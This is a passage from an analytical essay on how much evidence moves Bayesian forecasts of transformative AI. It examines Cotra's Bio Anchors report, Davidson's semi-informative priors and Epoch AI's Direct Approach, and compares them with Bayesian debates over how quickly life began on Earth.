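posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the data under A / probability of the data under B)

Let A be 10^30 FLOP and B be 10^40. If either is the true requirement, every run up to 10^26 was certain to fall short. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

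The same holds for whole priors. Suppose one modeler uses the log-uniform prior from 10^22 to 10^36 FLOP, and a second uses the same prior below 10^26 but spreads the remaining 71 percent log-uniformly from 10^26 to 10^46. Both gave non-arrival a 71 percent chance, so both gain 0.49 bits from it, but their median waits are five and ten years. Past training runs can't show which prior is better, because the two differ only above today's compute.

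Further growth in compute would eventually distinguish the two priors, because the narrower one is refuted if effective compute reaches 10^36 without producing transformative AI. But the absence of transformative AI counts against a compute requirement only after developers reach it, and the forecast was supposed to predict when that would happen. To choose between 10^30 and 10^40 sooner, a forecaster needs a different observation that is more probable under one requirement than the other, and a defensible estimate of both probabilities.

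Schad and colleagues look for this problem before collecting real data. The analyst picks a true value, simulates the data it would produce, and computes the posterior. She then checks the contraction and the posterior's distance from the true value, measured in posterior standard deviations. Low contraction and a small distance together mean the model is poorly identified, since the posterior covers the truth only because it is still wide. If a compute forecaster simulated worlds with requirements of 10^30 and 10^40, both would produce the same record of failed runs and therefore the same posterior.

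### The precedent of the origin of life

Astronomers have studied a similar problem in which the evidence is a single observation. Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, and many writers have inferred from this that life starts easily wherever conditions allow. In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, Spiegel and Turner (2011) asked how much of this inference came from the evidence.

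Their unknown is λ, the average number of times life would start per billion years on a planet like the early Earth. If intelligent observers take billions of years to evolve, they can only find themselves on planets where life began early, however rare such planets are. Spiegel and Turner allow for this by dividing the probability that life starts as early as it did by the probability that it starts early enough for people to exist now:

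likelihood = [1 − exp(−λ × t1)] / [1 − exp(−λ × t2)]

Here t1 is the time within which life did appear, and t2 is the time within which it had to appear. In their optimistic case, these are 0.2 and 3 billion years. The likelihood is close to 1 if λ is very large and close to t1/t2, or 1/15, if λ is very small. The early start therefore favours a very high rate over a very low one by a factor of at most 15. In a conservative case, with 0.8 and 0.9 billion years, the factor is only 1.1.

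The likelihood is flat at both extremes, so the posterior keeps the shape of the prior there. Life starting once per trillion years and once per quadrillion years fit the evidence equally well, as do 10^30 and 10^40 FLOP.

Spiegel and Turner then overlaid prior and posterior curves for three priors, with λ running up to 1,000 per billion years. The priors were uniform in λ, uniform in 1/λ (the average waiting time), and log-uniform. Cumulative curves showed that the evidence did not affect all three alike. For both uniform priors, the posterior closely traced the prior, implying that life starts easily if the prior was uniform in λ and hardly ever starts if it was uniform in waiting time. In density plots, the effects looked much the same for all three priors, with a roughly tenfold jump near λ = 0.5.

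With a log-uniform prior and a lower bound of 10^−3 per billion years, the evidence did cut the probability that λ was below 1, from 50 percent to about 12 percent. But the lower bound was arbitrary too. Spiegel and Turner also tried 10^−11 and 10^−22, which correspond roughly to life starting once in the galaxy and once in the observable universe. In a hypothetical case where life appeared within 10 million years, lowering the bound hardly changed the median estimate of λ, so the result would have looked robust to a researcher who reported only the median. The value that λ exceeded with about 95 percent confidence, however, fell without limit as the bound was lowered.

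They used the same reasoning to explain an earlier, optimistic analysis by Lineweaver and Davis, which had in effect assumed a uniform prior on the chance of life starting within a billion years. They thought this assumption, rather than the early start of life, produced the conclusion. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) also attributes the result to a prior that was unintentionally informative.

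Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, applied information gain to the model. They thought the data too weak to settle λ, so they asked how much various discoveries would add to current knowledge, measuring the gain from a posterior that already included the fossil record rather than from the original prior. The answers depended heavily on the prior's upper bound. With a bound of 10 per billion years, older traces of life added almost nothing once they dated to within about 30 million years of the planet becoming habitable. Lowering the bound, as a long series of failed laboratory experiments might justify, produced larger gains, because cutting off part of the range raises the remaining probabilities. The log-uniform compute prior also gains its bits this way. Chen and Kipping concluded that one number is not enough to describe the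 result when different experiments change a posterior in different ways.

The most substantial reply to Spiegel and Turner tries to do without the prior. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, confirmed that the log-uniform posterior still depends on its arbitrary lower bound. He then compared only the extremes, a very fast and a very slow start to life, while treating the time that intelligence takes to evolve as unknown. The ratio of their likelihoods, called a Bayes factor, involves no prior on λ. When life appears early enough, its lower limit is simple:

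Bayes factor for a fast start ≥ habitable lifetime of the planet / (2 × time until the first evidence of life)

With a habitable lifetime of 5.3 billion years and disputed carbon traces that appear after 0.3 billion years, this gives a factor of 8.7. Undisputed microfossils are younger and give 2.8. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, used a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago. That raised the factor to about 13, above the conventional threshold of 10 for strong evidence. He cautions that the date may prove wrong and that planets like the early Earth may be rare. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) argues for assessing the probabilities as they stood before life began, which removes the selection effect and also gives a factor above 10.

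Brewer and colleagues accept the data and Bayes' rule but conclude that the early start "does not rule out pessimistic possibilities". Their disagreement with Kipping is smaller than it looks, because a Bayes factor of 13 multiplies whatever odds a person already had. A sceptic who began at 100 to 1 against a fast start would still be at about 8 to 1 against. Kipping's method separates the evidence from the prior, but one still needs a prior to reach a conclusion. The method also leaves out intermediate rates, which Kipping justifies by citing a prior that treats them as unlikely.

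Both sides agree that finding life of independent origin would help. Spiegel and Turner calculated that finding it on Mars would sharply reduce the probability that life arises at a very low rate, because people could have existed whether or not Mars had life. Until then, astronomers have life's early appearance on Earth, which is more probable if life starts quickly than if it starts slowly. By contrast, a forecaster who applies Kipping's method to the fact that transformative AI has not yet arrived, comparing a requirement of 10^30 FLOP with one of 10^40, gets a Bayes factor of exactly 1.

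## How much of the 2020 Bio Anchors forecast came from its requirement distribution?

Cotra used six hypotheses to estimate the compute requirement with 2020 algorithms. Each is called an anchor because it is tied to a biological quantity. She gave much less time to growth in spending and improvements in chips and algorithms.

### Six anchors and a reserve

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
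|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to about age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
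| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

The three horizon anchors share a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the computation the network performs per second of experience, about 10^16 FLOP. H is the effective horizon in seconds. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, and K is a constant fitted to machine-learning experiments. The compute requirement is proportional to H, so each order of magnitude of uncertainty about H adds one to the uncertainty about the requirement. Cotra let H range from one second to 32 years, or nine orders of magnitude, and divided that range "somewhat arbitrarily" into short, medium and long.

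The genome anchor uses the same approach with only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters and a horizon of one to 32 years. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything this compact. She kept the anchor mainly as a guess at how much long-horizon training an ordinary network would need.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds to get 10^24 FLOP. She then raised the median by a factor of 1,000, partly because existing systems need far more experience than people do. She estimated that GPT-3's training text would take about 100 human lifetimes to read. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10^16 seconds of animal history by 10^25 FLOP per second, assuming that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm.

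Cotra thought researchers could probably improve on natural selection, which was a reason to lower the evolution figure. She did not lower it, partly because a cut of several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which seemed strange to her. She therefore did not place the anchors independently, so their orderly spread is weaker evidence for the range than it appears.

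Cotra set the weights from the top down. She put 90 percent on the evolution anchor's compute or less being enough, and 80 percent on the long-horizon anchor's compute or less being enough, then divided the 80 percent among five anchors. She said she could also respect a figure of 25 percent instead of the 10 percent she reserved for "none of these", and a figure closer to a third instead of the 80 percent.

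Evidence from past training runs changed the requirement distribution little. Cotra cut the probability on compute levels that developers had already reached, which raised the median of the lifetime anchor from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. But under her final weights, the cut removed less than 7 percent of the total probability, an information gain of at most a tenth of a bit. The remaining distribution still spanned more than twenty orders of magnitude.

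### From the distribution to 2052

*Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the report's headline results as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. It also lists the growth inputs, which are enough for a rough reconstruction. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, and Cotra assumed the price would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it hit 1 percent of GDP, which would grow by 3 percent a year. The computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, and the reconstruction uses three.

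On these inputs, the largest run in 2031 costs $8 billion and is equivalent to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. In 2052 it costs about half a trillion dollars and is equivalent to about 6 × 10^35. Turning these amounts into probabilities requires assuming a width for each anchor. If each one is a bell curve with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, her weights give an 11 percent chance of arrival by 2031 and 55 percent by 2052. That width was chosen because it comes close to her published results.

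In this reconstruction, the median compute requirement is about 10^35 FLOP, and the median forecast date is when effective compute reaches that amount. The median date therefore depends on both the requirement and the growth of effective compute. The spread of dates around it comes entirely from the requirement distribution, because every growth input is a single number.

Growth in effective compute also slows to about 0.23 orders of magnitude a year once spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s. From then on, each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays arrival by more than four years. An error in the brain estimate would shift arrival even more. Cotra notes that changing the network's running computation by one order of magnitude changes training compute by about two, because a larger network also needs more data. At the later pace, that would shift the three horizon anchors,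 which carry 65 percent of the weight, by more than eight years.

Using Cotra's own alternative weights changes the forecast more than that. If the probability that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less compute is enough drops from 80 percent to a third, the reconstructed probability of transformative AI by 2052 falls from 55 percent to about a quarter. The data and growth inputs are the same in both cases. A median in the 2050s therefore depends on a judgement about which Cotra thought reasonable people could differ widely.

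Cotra also published conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives their medians as 2090 and 2040. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 is 2 percent in the conservative version, 18 percent in her best guess and 45 percent in the aggressive version, and the chance by 2100 ranges from 60 to 90 percent. Some of this range comes from different assumptions about growth in the compute developers can afford. As Barnett points out in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, developers in the conservative version never come close to affording the evolution anchor this century. The requirement distribution therefore doesn't account for all fifty years between the medians.

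Alexander tried a variation in 2022, giving 20 percent weight each to the lifetime, short-horizon, medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors and none to the genome anchor. He also cut maximum spending to 0.1 percent of GDP, slowed economic growth and hardware progress, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much". But he made all the changes at once, and some push the median later while others push it earlier. Large effects could have offset each other, so his result does not show that the weights are unimportant.

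### Did the report narrow anyone's uncertainty?

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett questioned how much a reader learns from the forecast. Cotra put the probability of transformative AI at 10 percent within 11 years of 2020 and 80 percent within 80 years, which is close to the range of 10 to 100 years he had believed in beforehand.

He thought the forecast should be even wider, because Cotra had called her growth numbers "much more tentative and unstable" than her anchor distributions. He also thought there was about an 80 percent chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. Together, the two corrections made the forecast later and more uncertain.

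In the reconstruction, if the price of computation halves every 3.5 years instead of 2.5, effective compute in 2052 is about 1.1 orders of magnitude lower and the median moves five or six years later. As one reader replied to Barnett, uncertainty about growth widens the distribution in both directions, so it adds probability in the near term too. If effective compute in 2031 is equally likely to be 1.5 orders of magnitude above or below the central figure, the chance of arrival by then rises from 11 to about 12 percent, because the gain on the high side is larger than the loss on the low side.

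Barnett's comparison is informal, because "10 to 100 years" doesn't specify how probability is distributed within that range. One person with that view could expect AI in 15 years and another in 80, and the report gives both a reason to change their forecasts. He also granted that the report counts against forecasts that put AI centuries away, such as the economist Robin Hanson's, although few people he had talked to believed them. His case is strongest for someone who already spread probability fairly evenly over the century. That person gets a method and assumptions to argue with, but ends up with almost the same distribution. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* on his blog, Cold Takes.

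### The dispute over hardware

Nostalgebraist instead varied how far computation per dollar would improve before progress stopped, and recorded the resulting chance of transformative AI by 2100. The steps below combine a 144-fold "conventional" improvement with various further gains.

| Total hardware improvement | Orders of magnitude | Chance by 2100 | Percentage points per extra order of magnitude |
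|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34% | |
| 144 × 6 | 2.9 | 52% | 6.1 |
| 144 × 600 | 4.9 | 66% | 7.0 |
| 144 × 60,000 | 6.9 | 78% | 6.0 |

The last row is Cotra's own assumption. Nostalgebraist was astonished that the model still gave 34 percent with 2020 computers. That figure includes algorithmic progress and higher spending, which raise effective compute even if chips never improve.

Dan Luu, a software engineer reviewing the record of futurists, then cited these numbers as a sign that the model was broken. He took the 34 percent to be the result for a 144-fold improvement. On that reading, a sixfold gain adds 18 percentage points, or 23 points per order of magnitude, while the next ten-thousandfold gain adds only 26 points in total. Luu called the results nonsense and said the hardware estimate had come out of thin air, so anyone who used the model to reach 80 percent had "basically picked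 a random number that happens to be 80%".

Luu corrected his essay after a reply from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and one of the report's two technical advisors, who disclosed that the report's author was his wife. Christiano pointed out that the 34 percent was the result for no improvement. The step to 52 percent therefore covers about three orders of magnitude and the step to 78 percent covers four, so the increases of 18 and 26 points are roughly proportional to the orders of magnitude covered.

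Christiano then explained why the steps are so even. The report spreads transformative AI over about 20 orders of magnitude of compute, which works out at around 5 percent for each one. Multiplying by growth gives the chance per year:

chance per year ≈ growth in orders of magnitude a year / width of the distribution

In the reconstruction, effective compute grows by about 0.37 orders of magnitude a year until spending reaches its ceiling. Dividing by 20 gives 1.9 percentage points a year, in line with Christiano's figure of "a couple percent per year". After the ceiling, the rate drops to about 1.2 points. Cotra's headline dates show a similar pattern, averaging 1.9 points a year from 2031 to 2052 and about 0.6 from then to 2100. Later data showed growth of about one order of magnitude a year, and at that pace the same distribution would give 5 points a year.

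The reply refutes Luu's arithmetic and partly answers his point about hardware. Christiano argued that physics sets an upper bound on chip progress and ordinary extrapolation sets a lower bound. He accepted that the range between them is large, but considered it minor next to the uncertainty about training requirements. He also noted that the upper bound matters much less for forecasts 10 or 20 years ahead than for 2100.

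The reply is closer to a concession, though, on the charge that the forecast restates its prior. A distribution with 5 percent on each of 20 orders of magnitude is the log-uniform prior, and the annual probability is the yearly growth in compute, measured in orders of magnitude, divided by the number of orders of magnitude the modeler chose to cover. If Cotra had spread the same probability over 30 orders of magnitude, the annual probability would have fallen by a third, and the training runs up to 2020 could hardly have shown her to be wrong.

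Christiano supported the wide distribution by pointing out that varying the horizon of a brain-scale network gives a range of requirements similar to the span from a human lifetime to evolution. These two approaches are not very independent, because the lifetime anchor and the horizon anchors both start from the estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain. Cotra also chose the longest horizon to exceed the time a human ancestor needed to grow up and reproduce. The agreement makes the range more plausible than an arbitrary one, but someone who rejects biological analogies has no reason to accept the range.

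He also said the objections he found most plausible would come from someone looking at current AI systems and judging directly that transformative AI is close, or that it probably is not. Either judgement would use evidence that the anchors leave out.

### What happens if only the central anchor remains?

In his February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander argued that the strange anchors had not mattered much. He wrote that the highest and lowest cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if it keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-scale network with a medium horizon (hours to days). He gave no figures, but the reconstruction can provide some. It keeps the 10 percent reserve and gives the remaining 90 percent either to all six anchors or to the medium-horizon anchor alone.

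| | All six anchors | Medium horizon only |
|---|---|---|
| Median requirement | 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP | 8 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Standard deviation, leaving out the reserve | 4.6 orders of magnitude | 3.0 orders of magnitude |
| Chance of arrival by 2031 | 11% | 4% |
| Chance that the requirement exceeds 10^40 FLOP, including the reserve | 21% | 13% |

Alexander's claim holds up very well for the median date, because the two versions differ by about half a year. With Cotra's weights, the average of the six medians happens to be 10^34.6 FLOP, very close to the medium-horizon anchor's 10^34.5.

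But the chance of arrival by 2031 falls by nearly two-thirds. Removing a low anchor and a high one of similar weight takes probability from both sides of the median, so the median stays put while the distribution narrows. Differences between the six anchors' medians account for 57 percent of the variance in the full version, and all of that disappears when only one anchor remains.

For decisions, this matters most in the early tail. Nearly a third of the 11 percent comes from the lifetime anchor, which has a weight of only 5 percent, and about half comes from the short-horizon anchor. A government or company asking whether it must prepare within a decade would get very different answers from the two versions. The low anchors also gave some probability to the much earlier dates that forecasters later took seriously. An unchanged median shows that the central estimate doesn't depend on the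 exotic anchors, but not that the rest of the forecast is equally robust.

### What changed Cotra's mind by 2022

Two years after the report, Cotra moved her personal median for transformative AI from about 2052 to 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent, and put the probability by 2050 at 60 percent. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance.

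| Reason for a shorter forecast | What it rested on | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Automating most AI research would be enough, even before AI can automate science as a whole | Further thought and discussion | Requirement: smaller network, shorter horizon |
| The first transformative systems may not need to learn new skills efficiently | The lower bar above, with little new experimental evidence | Requirement: shorter horizon |
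| A scaled-up language model deserves its own anchor | An idea she already had in 2020 but had given little attention | Requirement: horizon of about one second |
| Profitable AI would attract research money, and AI would speed up research | An argument from the researcher Carl Shulman and work by Davidson | Growth in spending, hardware and algorithms |
| Deep learning had continued to improve with scale | Two years of results | Modestly more confidence that scaling 2020 methods would suffice |
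| Some benchmarks had fallen faster than forecasters expected | Test results | No particular input; a general shift of uncertain size |
| A dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed | A corrected estimate | Starting level of compute, with growth unchanged |

The three reasons at the top all lowered the requirement, and none came mainly from a new measurement. For example, replacing the 32-second median horizon of Cotra's short-horizon anchor with the language-model anchor's one second lowers the requirement by 1.5 orders of magnitude. At the reconstructed pace of the 2020s and 2030s, that shifts the forecast by about four years. The correction to computation per dollar, which was based on data, shifts it by about two and a half.

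Cotra calculated that the change in her probability of transformative AI by 2036 implied a likelihood ratio of about 3, meaning that what she had learned was three times as likely if transformative AI would arrive by then as if it would not. But she counted "logical updates from thinking more" along with observations, so the ratio doesn't measure how strongly two years of AI progress favoured an early date. Much of it came from Cotra revising her prior after she reconsidered what kind of system would be transformative.

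Cotra also had reasons to lengthen the forecast, though she considered them much weaker. Companies had been slower to commercialise language models than she expected. The Chinchilla study, DeepMind's 2022 work on how best to divide computation between a model's size and its training data, also seemed to raise the requirement. Cotra had assumed that training data should grow as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, but the study indicated that it should grow in direct proportion. This meant more data, and so more computation, for a network whose size she had already fixed by analogy with the brain.

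A reader objected that the update went the wrong way. The study had found a way to reach a given level of performance with less compute, and developers could still use the old method if it worked better, so the discovery should bring transformative AI closer. Another reader explained that the result raises the compute requirement if the target is a network of a fixed size trained in the optimal way, but lowers it if the target is a fixed level of performance. The same result could therefore move the forecast date in either direction, depending on which target the modeler had assumed before seeing it.

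## How far have formal updates moved published forecasts?

Cotra allowed for past training runs by trimming her distribution by hand. Two other models apply Bayes' rule explicitly, so anyone can calculate how much the evidence changed each forecast. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) treats the history of AI research as a series of failed attempts to build AGI. Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) derives a compute requirement from the prediction errors of language models, then updates it on past training runs.

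### Failed years as evidence

Davidson starts from the rule of succession, which Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AGI, the rule assumes that every year of research has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the share of successes.

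With no failures yet, this rule gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years. Davidson replaces the 50 percent with a first-trial probability, f, that suits an ambitious research project. He usually keeps one imaginary success, so the starting share equals f if there are 1/f − 1 imaginary failures. After n real failures:

chance on the next trial = 1 / [1 + (1/f − 1) + n] = 1 / (n + 1/f)

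chance within the next m trials = m / (n + m + 1/f − 1)

Davidson counts 64 failed years from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began, to the end of 2020. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated explainer, counts 65 by 2021. With 65 failures, Davidson's central value of 1/300 falls to 1/365, and his preferred range of 1/100 to 1/1000 becomes 1/165 to 1/1065. The evidence lowers the central value by 18 percent, whereas starting from 1/1000 instead of 1/300 lowers the updated value by about two-thirds.

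The table applies the formula to 64 failures.

| First-trial probability | Chance within 16 years, before any failures | Chance by 2036, after 64 failures | Chance the prior gave to 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 61% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 82% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 94% |

Laplace's prior undergoes by far the largest update and still ends with the highest forecast, because it started so high. The record of failures favours 1/300 over Laplace's prior by a factor of more than 50, but it favours 1/1000 over 1/100 by a factor of only 1.5. It can therefore rule out Laplace's prior, which no one defends, but gives little help in choosing within Davidson's range. The information gain for his central value is 0.28 bits.

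Davidson bases that range on four comparisons. He lists 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to build and eventually did, with a median completion time of 75 years. After adjusting for the list containing only successes, he gets a conservative estimate of 1 in 300. Notable mathematical conjectures give a higher figure, with about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year. He also considers how often technology has transformed society and how many transformative technologies researchers are now trying to build. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

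The strength of the update also depends on judgement. With v imaginary successes instead of one, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(1/f + n/v). If f is 1/100, fifty failures reduce it to 1/600 when v is 0.1, to 1/150 when v is 1, and to 1/105 when v is 10. Davidson prefers values from 0.5 to 1, largely because the resulting updates seem reasonable to him. The choice within that range matters little, since lowering v to 0.5 reduces his central estimate from 4.2 to 3.6 percent.

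### Counting compute instead of years

Davidson also defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of compute used to train an AI system. A tenfold increase then contains about 231 trials, because 1.01 to the power of 231 is about 10.

He starts with a dollar's worth of computation at 1956 prices. By 2020, a dollar bought eleven orders of magnitude more computation, and spending on the largest run had reached $4.6 million. Together these increases amount to nearly 18 orders of magnitude, or about 4,100 failed trials. For 2036, he assumes that computation becomes another 100 times cheaper and that the largest run costs either $100 million, which adds about 770 trials, or $100 billion, which adds about 1,470.

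In his central case, he finds the first-trial probability by assuming that one doubling of total research effort is equivalent to about five doublings of training compute. An annual chance of 1/300 then corresponds to roughly 1/6,300 per compute trial. The failures reduce this to about 1/10,400, a cut of 40 percent, compared with 18 percent when the trials are calendar years. They also narrow the tenfold range of starting values to about fourfold. The evidence therefore has a larger effect when the trials are increases in compute, although the choice of f still matters more than the evidence.

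The forecast still rises because compute was expected to grow quickly. The probability of AGI by 2036 is 7 percent under the lower spending assumption and 13 percent under the higher one. Davidson's overall estimate is 15 percent when trials are defined by compute, compared with 8 percent for researcher-years and 4 percent for calendar years. The 15 percent is an average of four versions, two of which start counting trials only once brain-scale computation became affordable, which excludes most of the failures.

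Because the rule sets no upper limit on the compute requirement, the failures up to 2020 leave half the remaining probability more than 10,000 trials ahead. With the central conversion, this raises the median requirement from about 10^33 FLOP to over 10^68. Davidson lists the missing limit among the framework's weaknesses. It has little effect on the forecast for 2036, but it helps explain why his combined forecast gives AGI only a 20 percent chance by 2100.

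Davidson calls his output a prior. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly totals of research inputs and the news that AGI did not yet exist. This person would not know how close current systems were to AGI, and readers who do know can update further. In a footnote, Davidson grants that the distribution is technically also a posterior, since it already takes into account the failures to build AGI up to 2020.

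He also uses the weakness of the evidence to challenge sceptics. Because the failure to build AGI so far lowers the forecast so little, a probability below about 5 percent for AGI by 2036 has to come either mainly from expecting, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or from evidence that his framework leaves out.

### From prediction errors to a compute requirement

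The Direct Approach tries to base the requirement on measurements. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, introduced the method.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. DeepMind's Chinchilla study trained over 400 models and fitted a formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, since human writing is partly unpredictable. The loss above E measures how far the model's writing differs statistically from human writing, and so how quickly an ideal judge could tell them apart. For a judge who starts undecided and stops at 90 percent confidence:

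tokens a human judge needs ≈ slowdown factor × 1.8 / (loss above E)

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that if an expert can't distinguish a model's work from a human expert's over a long enough text, the model is at least as competent as the human. They apply this to scientific papers to estimate how much compute should be enough to automate research. The slowdown factor allows for people being worse than an ideal judge at telling the two apart.

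Epoch AI polled its staff on how long the text must be and got an 80 percent range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Its poll on the slowdown factor had a median of 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of 10 and 290. At the medians, a human would need about 21,000 tokens and an ideal judge about 400. The Chinchilla formula then puts the requirement at roughly 10^35 FLOP, eleven orders of magnitude more than Chinchilla used.

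The formula magnifies disagreement about the polled inputs. The loss above E falls so slowly with compute that a tenfold increase in the required text raises the compute requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude. The spread in the two polled inputs alone gives the compute requirement a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Form and constants of the scaling law | Measurements of language models |
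| Extending the law to 10^35 FLOP and to scientific writing | Judgement |
| Required text length | Staff poll, anchored to the length of a paper |
| Human slowdown factor | Staff poll |
| Update on past training runs | Observed non-arrival, with a chosen rule for smoothing |
| Rescaling towards 10^25 FLOP | Judgement |
| Growth in spending, hardware and algorithms | Measured trends, with some polled adjustments and limits |

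Barnett and Besiroglu describe an experiment that could measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop once they were 90 percent confident whether a human or a model had written it. Comparing their speed with an ideal judge's would give the factor.

### The update and the rescaling

The resulting distribution gives some probability to amounts of compute that developers have already used. Barnett and Besiroglu considered cutting off everything below the largest past run, about 10^25 FLOP, but rejected this because a failure at 10^25 should also count against requirements slightly above it. Lacking what they considered a principled method, they modelled arrival as a random event whose yearly rate rises with compute.

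Epoch AI's version uses three sets of past runs: eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. If R is the amount of compute at which the yearly rate equals one:

probability of non-arrival = exp[−8(10^17/R)^0.3 − 2(10^23/R)^0.3 − (10^25/R)^0.3]

The chosen exponent of 0.3 controls how smoothly the update fades out. With these numbers, the chance of non-arrival was 22 percent if R is 10^25 and 82 percent if it is 10^28. It was 99.8 percent for 10^35 and practically 100 percent for 10^40, so the runs can't distinguish between those two values.

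In a rough reconstruction that starts from a bell curve centred on 10^35 FLOP with a standard deviation of seven orders of magnitude, the update removes about 12 percent of the probability and raises the median to 10^36 FLOP. The information gain is about 0.1 bits. Barnett and Besiroglu published the earlier distribution and plotted the cumulative curves from before and after the update on the same axes, so readers can also check the original.

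Epoch AI then makes a larger change in the opposite direction. The method gives a soft upper bound, since a system could automate research without writing exactly as people do. To turn the bound into a central estimate, Epoch AI multiplies each requirement's distance from 10^25, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. In the reconstruction, the evidence had raised the median by one order of magnitude to 10^36, and this rescaling lowers it to about 10^33. The argument about upper bounds supports lowering the estimate, but the size of the reduction is a judgement.

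The rescaled median is close to what Barnett already believed. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, his first post on the approach, he gave a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP. A later comment on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, apparently also his, puts the centre near 10^32, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

### Outputs and revisions

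Epoch AI reports a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85 percent by 2050 and 91 percent by 2100, with a median of 2029. It presents these figures as the result of extrapolating trends, not as its authors' overall view. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett's own estimate was 47 percent before 2043.

Epoch AI kept a dated log of changes to the model, and these are the main ones:

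| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 31 July 2023 | Replaced a polled range for algorithmic progress, 0.35–0.75 orders of magnitude a year, with one from computer-vision research; added the adjustment for the upper bound |
| 23 August 2023 | Fixed a bug that produced extremely low requirements in a few simulations |
| 20 October 2023 | Raised spending growth from 34–91 to 146–246 percent a year and raised the range for algorithmic progress |
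| 9 January 2024 | Stopped scaling the plotted dates as if arrival before 2100 were certain |

None of the logged changes added a training run to the update. The October revision instead used data on growth in spending and algorithms. Epoch AI had based its earlier range for spending on the largest runs, and it switched to the trend for all significant runs.

The published description gives 146–246 percent for the spending input in its main text, but its technical appendix still has the 34–91 percent range that Epoch AI had replaced. The appendix also has the polled range for algorithms from before July 2023. The published results probably come from the higher spending range, because the older defaults gave a later median of 2036 and only a 70 percent chance by 2050, according to Hadshar in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.

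Outside tests suggest that the update limits how early the forecast can be, but that the polled inputs matter more and largely determine how late it can be. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (May 2024) reports a default median of 2033 for the interactive version. Requiring ten times as much text moved the median to 2057, and assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge moved it to 2076. Changes in the other direction had little effect, and the earliest median was 2025, because the update rules out most requirements that developers had already met.

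### Superforecasters' growth rates

Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, replaced Epoch AI's growth inputs with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and kept the distribution of compute requirements the same. Epoch's defaults here are those from before October 2023.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
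| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median arrival | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070, from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2070, when asked directly | – | 3.75% | 16% |

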